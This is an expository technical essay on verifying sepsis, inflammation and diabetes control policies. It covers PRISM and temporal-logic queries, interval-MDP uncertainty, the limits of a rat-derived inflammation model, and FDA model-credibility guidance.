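None of Gross's sepsis queries limits how long a harm may last. PCTL can set a deadline for "eventually", and Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, used this for a policy that orders blood platelets. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 2.9%. This is the probability that a shortage occurs by the deadline, and it doesn't show how long the shortage lasts.

The requirement "low blood pressure for no more than 12 hours at a stretch" needs a clock in the state, as the 15-hour infection limit does. The clock is a counter c that starts at zero. Whenever the patient moves to a state with low blood pressure, c goes up by one, to a maximum of 4, and otherwise it returns to zero. Each step is four hours, so c = 3 means 12 hours, which is still allowed, and c = 4 means the patient has exceeded the limit.

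In PRISM, each possible move sets the new value of the counter. If state 6 has low blood pressure and state 7 doesn't, a line of the model could be

[a0] s=5 -> 0.6:(s'=6)&(c'=min(c+1,4)) + 0.4:(s'=7)&(c'=0);

The counter c has five values, so the new model has at most 717 × 5 = 3,585 states. Many of these can't occur, because c is always zero in a state without low blood pressure. If a quarter of the original states have low blood pressure, about 1,250 states remain in the new model, which is small for a model checker.

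The obvious query for a trained policy uses G, which means "always":

P=? [ G (c < 4) ]

But a patient who dies after eight hours of low blood pressure also satisfies this formula. A policy could score well because its patients die early. A safer query requires survival too:

P=? [ (c < 4) U "survived" ]

To require a probability of at least 80%, replace "P=?" with "P>=0.8". Pmax=? gives the best value that any policy could achieve.

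The counter can also stay out of the model. According to PRISM's *Property specification*, a page of the tool's manual, its queries can use linear temporal logic as well as PCTL. With X for "next", the limit forbids four low blocks in a row:

P=? [ G !("low" & (X "low") & (X X "low") & (X X X "low")) ]

The explicit counter has the advantage that a policy can use it, since COOL-MC handles only policies without memory. Gross suggests adding relevant history to the state to get around this limit, but the network would need retraining with c as a 48th input.

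A duration query depends heavily on the assumption that a patient's history doesn't matter within a cluster. Suppose a cluster with low blood pressure contains two equally common kinds of patient. One kind has a 0.3 probability of staying low for another four-hour block, and the other has a 0.9 probability. The second kind stays longer and contributes more of the recorded steps, so counting transitions across all the steps gives a single probability of 0.825. The model then predicts that 0.825³, or 56%, of episodes exceed 12 hours, when the true figure is 38%. For episodes longer than 48 hours, it predicts 10%, when the true figure is 14%.

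The label "low" here means the bottom quarter of this model's values. A clinician would also have to replace that cutoff with a pressure that is dangerous in itself.

### Carrying estimation error into the proof

Model checking treats the estimated probabilities as exact. Suppose the 0.8 in the toy model came from 20 survivors among 25 patients. A 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from 0.59 to 0.93, so survival under treatment A could be between 0.72 and 0.95, even if every other number is exact. The statement "survival is at least 0.8" is therefore true of the estimated model but unproved for the real process. With 2,000 survivors among 2,500 patients, the lower end of the range for survival under treatment A would be about 0.85, and the statement would hold with 95% confidence.

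*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines an interval Markov decision process as one in which every transition in the model has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The program works backwards as before, but in each state it uses the least favourable probabilities that lie within the bounds and add up to 1. The policy achieves the resulting value for every model within the bounds.

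Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, show how much forecast uncertainty can matter in treating high blood pressure. Their method gives doctor and patient a list of acceptable treatments at each visit. Any sequence of choices from these lists must lose at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (about 11 days in full health) compared with the best treatment, under every plausible forecast of blood pressure and cholesterol. The method could guarantee this, with real alternatives on the lists, for 93.6% of about 32 million adults. When it ignored forecast uncertainty, it met the limit for only 0.2%.

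Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, similarly keep as many actions as possible while ensuring that a temporal requirement holds for all probabilities within the bounds. This could improve on Gross's shield, which rejects any action that looks even slightly worse than the best, although such small differences may be due to chance.

Intervals become very wide when a model has many transitions and few records. For 95% confidence that every interval is correct, the 5% chance of error must be divided among all of them. With 112,821 transitions, each interval can have only about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of being wrong. Even if an outcome followed all 21 recorded uses of a treatment, the interval for its probability would extend down to 48%. Lower bounds on survival from such intervals would probably be too low to be useful. *Probabilistic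 Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same tendency in a navigation task, where interval-based guarantees became much more conservative as the model grew.

Parametric models can narrow the intervals when some transitions have a common cause. If two states in the toy model were known to have the same recovery probability, and 20 of 25 patients recovered in each, pooling them as 40 of 50 would raise the lower end of the interval from 0.59 to 0.66. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, extend this to transitions that depend on the same unknown quantities through different formulas. Each interval rules out some values of those quantities, and the remaining values give a tighter model. The method requires knowing these formulas, and nobody knows them for clusters of sepsis patients.

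An earlier paper by the same researchers deals with two sources of uncertainty at once. The policy will run in a new environment, and even the environments used for testing are known only from samples. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) proceed as follows:

1. Draw 600 environments at random. Train the policy on half of them and keep the other half for verification.
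2. Run up to a million simulations in each verification environment, count the transitions and build an interval model. Each interval model contains the true environment with a probability of at least 99.99%.
3. Compute the policy's worst-case performance in each interval model, and record the lowest value.

Their theorem then limits the risk that the policy does worse than this value in a new environment from the same source. In one example, a drone has to reach a target without crashing in varying weather. The lowest value was a 0.71 probability of success. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new weather conditions would give a lower probability. Across 1,000 new conditions, the probability of success fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. If the 300 verification environments had been known exactly, the limit at the same confidence would have been about 1.5%, so roughly 1.2 percentage points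 of the 2.7% come from having to estimate them.

For sepsis, each environment might be a hospital. The method would need hundreds of hospitals drawn at random from those that might use the policy, and enough records from each to give narrow intervals. Even then, the intervals would account only for error from limited data. In the cluster with two kinds of patient, more records would narrow the interval around 0.825, but the predicted share of long episodes would still be wrong.

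## Whether the patient model can carry the conclusion

A result obtained in a model applies to a real patient only if three premises hold:

- The model's behaviours include the patient's.
- The controller as built behaves like the controller in the equations.
- The formula captures the harm that clinicians want to prevent.

Measurements are needed to show that the inflammation model's equations describe a patient, and more simulations cannot replace them. Earlier sections covered most of the formula's faults, but the history of the patient model shows one more.

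### Four equations fitted to rats

The inflammation controller's patient model comes from *Predicting Experimental Sepsis Survival with a Mathematical Model of Acute Inflammation*, the 2021 paper by Barber and colleagues. They placed clots containing *E. coli* bacteria in the abdomens of genetically identical rats. Their model has four differential equations, for bacteria (B), the pro-inflammatory response (M), the anti-inflammatory response (A) and tissue damage. In outline, Barber and colleagues write the first as

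dB/dt = release from the clot + growth − local killing − k5·B·M / (1 + kA·A)

The last term contains the trade-off that the controller has to manage, because A is in the denominator and raising A slows the killing of bacteria. In the other equations, bacteria and damage both increase inflammation, strong inflammation causes more damage, and inflammation and damage both raise A.

The researchers calibrated the model on 31 rats in three groups, with average doses of 128, 248 and 505 million bacteria. They killed each rat at a time between 24 and 96 hours and counted its bacteria, so they never followed one animal's infection over time. They fitted seven of the model's 26 parameters to the counts and took most of the others from earlier models, some of which were of humans. The fit explained 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the counts. Fitting a different set of seven parameters worked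 about equally well, so the data do not identify a single best version of the model.

Barber and colleagues also required the fitted model to produce a specific outcome at each dose: recovery at the lowest, death after the bacteria cleared at the middle one, and death with a persistent infection at the highest. The model can therefore produce all three partly because it was fitted to do so.

Barber and colleagues validated the model on 27 other rats with known doses and approximate times of death. A simulated rat dies when its damage reaches a critical level. With this level set between 49.8 and 55, the model correctly sorted 26 of the 27 rats (96%) into those that died within 24 hours and those that lived longer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the critical level using the same 27 rats. The inputs for the simulated rats also differed only in dose, and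 the researchers acknowledge that a simple cut-off on dose would have predicted these deaths about as well.

The first bacterial counts in the rat experiment came at 24 hours, nine hours after a 15-hour limit would have expired. The researchers did not measure inflammatory proteins or test whether raising the anti-inflammatory response prolongs an infection. The controller works by raising that response, so its main effect in the model has no direct support from the experiment.

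### From acute sepsis to chronic inflammation

Palanques-Tost and colleagues say they adapted the rat model to represent chronic inflammation, but they do not list the adapted equations or their units. The published numbers show some of the differences from the original rat model.

| | Rat model | Chronic-inflammation version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition before infection | Healthy | Already inflamed |
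| Arrival of bacteria | Gradual; half leave the clot in about 20 hours | All at once, at time 200 |
| Length of run | Compared with 96 hours of data | 800 time units |
| Rate at which inflammation kills bacteria | 1.8 | 12 to 15 |
| Damage | 53 counts as death | Anything below 150 is acceptable |
| Treatment | None | A circuit raises anti-inflammatory proteins |

The bacterial load is probably measured in millions of bacteria. The starting loads of 0 to 500 resemble the rats' doses, and the 407 in the published simulations is also a clot's capacity in the rat model, in millions of bacteria. On that scale, the threshold of 0.1 is 100,000 bacteria.

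If the damage units also carried over from the rat model, the damage clause is far too lenient. Damage could settle at 140 and satisfy the formula, although the rat model treats an animal with damage of 53 as dead. Palanques-Tost and colleagues may have rescaled damage, and publishing the adapted equations would show whether they did.

The 15-hour limit also depends on parts of the model that changed. In one of Barber and colleagues' simulations, a rat given the lowest dose took 37 hours to recover fully. An infection can clear much faster if the bacteria arrive all at once and inflammation kills them seven or eight times as quickly. The killing rates may be in different units, but either way the rat data do not support a clearance time under 15 hours.

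Modelling chronic inflammation is a further extrapolation, because the rat model covers only the acute immune response. That limit was reasonable for animals that usually died or recovered quickly. In the rat model, inflammation can persist after the bacteria have gone, because it damages tissue and the damage renews the inflammation. Barber and colleagues call this state "aseptic death". The chronic version appears to use the same loop for a patient who lives with inflammation for 800 hours, or about a month.

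The controller may also push the model beyond the range it was designed for. The parameter kA was set to 7.08 so that the anti-inflammatory response could block at most 75% of inflammation's effect. The equation reaches 75% when A is about 0.42, but if a circuit raised A to 2, it would give 93%. The rat study does not show whether the body would respond that way.

The study supports the general picture that, in humans, the response that clears an infection can also injure tissue, and that small differences between patients can decide the outcome. It doesn't support a prediction in hours, because the model reduces the differences between species to a single scaling factor for bacteria, and Barber and colleagues note that they calibrated it only to abdominal infections in rats.

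### How much error a pass can absorb

Suppose that the real and modelled values of every quantity never differ by more than e. One can then work out how far the robustness of any STL formula could differ between the two traces:

1. The margin of a predicate such as "B ≤ 0.1" is 0.1 − B, so it differs by at most e.
2. If every number in a list changes by at most e, so do the minimum and the maximum of the list. This covers "and", "or", "always" and "eventually".
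3. "Not" only reverses the sign, so the size of the difference stays the same.

The robustness of the whole formula therefore differs by at most e between the modelled and real traces. If the modelled trace's robustness is above e, the real trace's robustness is above zero, so the patient also satisfies the formula.

The infection clause can't have a robustness above 0.1, so under this condition the model would have to predict the bacterial load to within 0.1 at every moment, on a scale that runs to 500. That is 0.02% of the range, or 100,000 bacteria if the unit is a million. In the rats' lowest-dose group, the standard error of the average dose alone was 15 million, 150 times as large. No model of an infection is likely to predict the load that accurately.

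Fortunately, the condition is stricter than the infection limit needs. The formula requires only one low value in each 15-hour window, so an error of 50 units at the peak is harmless if the real load still drops below 0.1 in time. A more realistic condition allows for errors of proportion and timing. Suppose the patient goes through the same course as the model, but each moment in it comes up to τ hours early or late, and the real load is at most r times the modelled one. The patient then meets the 15-hour limit if the model satisfies

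always eventually[0, 15 − 2τ] (B ≤ 0.1/r)

Any 15-hour window in the patient's illness covers at least 15 − 2τ hours of the modelled course, because the window's start may match a point up to τ hours later in the model and its end a point up to τ hours earlier. If the modelled load drops to 0.1/r somewhere in that stretch, the patient's load at the matching moment is at most 0.1.

This condition is still demanding, because errors in the bacterial growth rate compound. An error of 0.1 per hour in the net rate changes the load by a factor of about 4.5 over 15 hours. With r at 4.5 and τ at one hour, the modelled load must reach 0.022 at least once every 13 hours. A virtual patient whose load starts at 407 and halves every hour drops below 0.1 after 12 hours, which satisfies the original limit. But the load takes 14.2 hours to reach 0.022, which is longer than the 13 hours allowed, so the virtual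 patient's pass does not show that the real patient would meet the original limit.

An error of 0.1 per hour in the growth rate is plausible. Two of the rats in the validation group received similar doses, 163 and 172 million bacteria. The first died within 48 hours, while the second lived for at least 96. Barber and colleagues reproduced the difference by lowering the growth rate from 1.27 to 1.2 per hour. In other simulations, all with a dose of 128 million bacteria, a growth rate of 1.2 led to recovery, 1.3 to death after the bacteria had cleared, and 1.4 to a persistent infection. Near a boundary between outcomes, a small error in the growth rate changes the course of the illness, and no moderate values of r and τ would cover it.

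It may be better to widen the range of patients the model covers than to rely on its accuracy. Barber and colleagues explored growth rates from 1 to 1.5 per hour, but the tests of the inflammation controller varied only the killing rate and the starting load. Varying the growth rate as well, in a random test or a proof, would cover more of the ways a patient could differ from the standard model. The controller might well fail for some of these patients, and it would be useful to know which.

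Whichever condition one uses, the model's errors have to be measured with the controller running. If the real bacterial load is higher than predicted, the circuit produces a different output, which changes how fast the body kills bacteria and so changes the load again. An error that stays small in untreated animals could grow in this loop, or the controller could correct it. Early measurements may not help the controller much, because the circuit senses only bacteria and damage, and in Barber and colleagues' simulations both were at first similar in infections with different outcomes.

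### The circuit in equations and in cells

The second premise concerns the controller. Palanques-Tost and colleagues call their model of the molecular network theoretical and warn that real circuits may not behave as it predicts. They suggest building the perceptron from two kinds of RNA that bind to each other to form an inactive complex.

The perceptron works by subtraction, so it is sensitive to small manufacturing errors. Suppose that during an infection, the production rates are 50 for Z1 and 60 for Z2. The difference is negative, so the output is almost zero and inflammation can fight the bacteria. If a cell produced Z1 25% faster than intended, its rate would be 62.5 and the output would rise to about 2.5. The circuit, which should be off during an infection, would then suppress inflammation.

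Slow binding would also cause a leak. At the intended production rates, an inactivation constant of 10 instead of the assumed 1,000 would raise the output from about 0.005 to about 0.47. A test of the controller should vary the circuit's parameters as well as the patient's, but the published tests did not.

Researchers have already built related circuits. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of neural computing in physical materials, describes a mixture of DNA strands that classifies handwritten digits outside any cell. It also covers "perceptgenes", which combine several inputs through gene regulation in bacteria, and perceptron-like units that use the gene-targeting system CRISPR and RNA molecules that bind one another. These CRISPR-based units are close to the mechanism the inflammation controller would need.

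Ron Weiss, who helped design the inflammation controller, runs a laboratory at MIT that works on such circuits. The lab's *Neuromorphic Bio-computing* reports a not-yet-published library of more than 400 multi-node circuits in mammalian cells. These circuits classify their inputs, which is easier than control because a classifier's output doesn't change what it senses next.

Feedback controllers also exist in mammalian cells. *Control systems for synthetic biology and a case-study in cell fate reprogramming* (2026) describes one in which a gene produces a protein along with an enzyme that turns off the gene's own activator. When the protein level rises, so does the enzyme level, and production slows. Experimenters added another protein that competes for the cell's gene-reading machinery and measured the output with and without feedback. The perceptron's equations leave out this competition,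 although any circuit in a living cell would face it.

That controller regulates a protein inside its own cell. The inflammation controller would have to detect bacteria, respond to tissue damage and change protein levels across a much larger volume, through many cells that differ from one another. None of the circuits described above does this in an animal.

### A better-tested model for diabetes

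The UVA/Padova simulator has much stronger evidence behind it. It models how glucose and insulin move through the body in type 1 diabetes. In 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-control algorithms. Developers could use simulation results to support a request to begin a human trial, but they still had to run the trial.

The evidence fits this limited purpose reasonably well. The equations draw on human studies of glucose and insulin after meals, and the developers later compared simulated glucose with measurements from 24 people with type 1 diabetes. The safety formulas also limit glucose itself, which a sensor can measure every few minutes while a controller is running. By contrast, each rat in the inflammation study provided only one bacterial count, and none had a controller.

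The simulator still has weaknesses. Its first version described low glucose poorly, and a 2013 update added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it drops. The verdict on a requirement such as "glucose never falls below 70" depends on low glucose values, where the early model was least reliable. Early versions also kept each virtual patient's insulin sensitivity constant through the day, whereas a real patient's sensitivity varies over the day and can change with exercise and illness.

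The FDA's acceptance does not extend to every model built from the same equations. Kwon and colleagues based their diabetes benchmark on the UVA/Padova family, but they added type 2 diabetes by combining parts of two models. Their virtual patients can also decline a recommended dose or meal. These changes suit a benchmark for comparing algorithms, but a company using it to justify a human trial would need evidence for the new parts.

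### FDA's steps for judging a model

FDA has separate guidance for models of medical devices and of drugs. Its device guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), applies to mechanistic models, such as equations for glucose and insulin. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained in a presentation that it does not cover standalone statistical or machine-learning models. The guidance would therefore apply to an insulin pump's patient model, but probably not to a sepsis model made of probabilities estimated from patient records.

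A molecular circuit that produces proteins in the body would more likely count as a biological product. For biological products, the relevant document is FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (June 2026). It covers machine learning, among other methods, and some of its concepts come from the engineering standard that the device guidance also uses. Neither document is legally binding.

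The table applies the device guidance's nine steps to the inflammation controller, because they are more detailed than the drug guidance and follow similar reasoning.

| Step | Applied to the inflammation controller |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question of interest | In people with chronic inflammation, does the circuit let any infection last longer than 15 hours? |
| 2. Define the context of use | For example, simulations help to choose which circuit to test in animals |
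| 3. Assess the model risk | Low if a wrong answer wastes an experiment; high if simulations alone justify treating a person |
| 4. Identify the evidence to collect | Available: bacterial counts from 31 rats and survival times of 27. Needed: checks of the code, and data on infections during anti-inflammatory treatment |
| 5. Set a goal for each kind of evidence | For example, how many animals to use and how closely the model must predict clearance times |
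| 6. Judge whether the plan would be sufficient | Discuss it with FDA before starting |
| 7. Carry out the plan | Run the experiments and the matching simulations |
| 8. Judge whether the results are sufficient | Compare the model's errors with the margin by which patients pass |
| 9. Report the assessment | Include the limitations and any goals that the model missed |

Pathmanathan says the question in step 1 should be about the real world and narrower than "Is the device safe?" The claim that a controller satisfies its formula on 99% of virtual patients would not answer such a question, because it is about the model. Applying it to people requires a further argument, which the remaining steps examine.

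Step 3 makes the required evidence depend on what is at stake. FDA's drug guidance divides model risk into how much weight the model has in the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A developer rates each as low, medium or high and must justify the rating. If simulations are the only support for a decision, the model's weight is generally high. The same four equations could therefore be good enough to choose between circuits for a laboratory test but far from adequate for choosing a patient's treatment.

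In this guidance, FDA uses "verification" to mean checking that the code is correct and the calculations are accurate. This differs from a formal proof that every virtual patient satisfies an STL formula, although the guaranteed enclosures in such a proof also limit numerical error. Verification in FDA's sense should include the robustness calculation, which would draw attention to the unexplained 50-unit gap between the inflammation controller's time points.

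Validation means comparing the model with the real world. The drug guidance encourages tests on independent data and says they can be essential for some uses. The 27-rat test is only partly independent, since the researchers used those rats to choose the critical damage level. The guidance also calls for checking whether the data and the model are adequate for each intended use. Survival times from untreated rats are relevant to predicting deaths from sepsis but are poor evidence about how long an infection lasts when a circuit is suppressing inflammation.

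The missing data also matter at step 8, where Pathmanathan recommends comparing the model's predictions with safety thresholds. A patient who clears an infection in 4 hours leaves far more room for error than one who takes 14, yet both count equally towards a 99% pass rate. Making this comparison for the inflammation results would require each patient's clearance time and an estimate of the model's error in hours.

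### Learned controllers in people

Frost and colleagues found in their review that few learned policies have reached this stage. Two examples from diabetes research illustrate what such trials can show.

Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin controller. In a randomised trial, 15 people with type 1 diabetes used each controller for 20 hours. Their glucose was in the healthy range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network evidently copied the original closely, at least during a short, supervised stay. But engineers had designed the original, so the trial is weak evidence about a policy that finds its own strategy in simulation.

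In a 2023 trial, Guangyu Wang and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning system that had learned from hospital records to recommend insulin doses. Average daily glucose in the 16 patients, all with type 2 diabetes, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other hospital care.

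The results before and during this trial are hard to compare because they measure different things. On past records, the system's doses differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.1 units, which measures agreement with physicians, while the trial measured glucose. Agreement doesn't show how well a system controls glucose, since a system could disagree with physicians and control it better than they do. To test how well a simulator predicts clinical results, researchers would have to simulate the trial's participants in advance, then compare the predicted and measured values of the same quantity, such as time in range or the longest unbroken period of low glucose.
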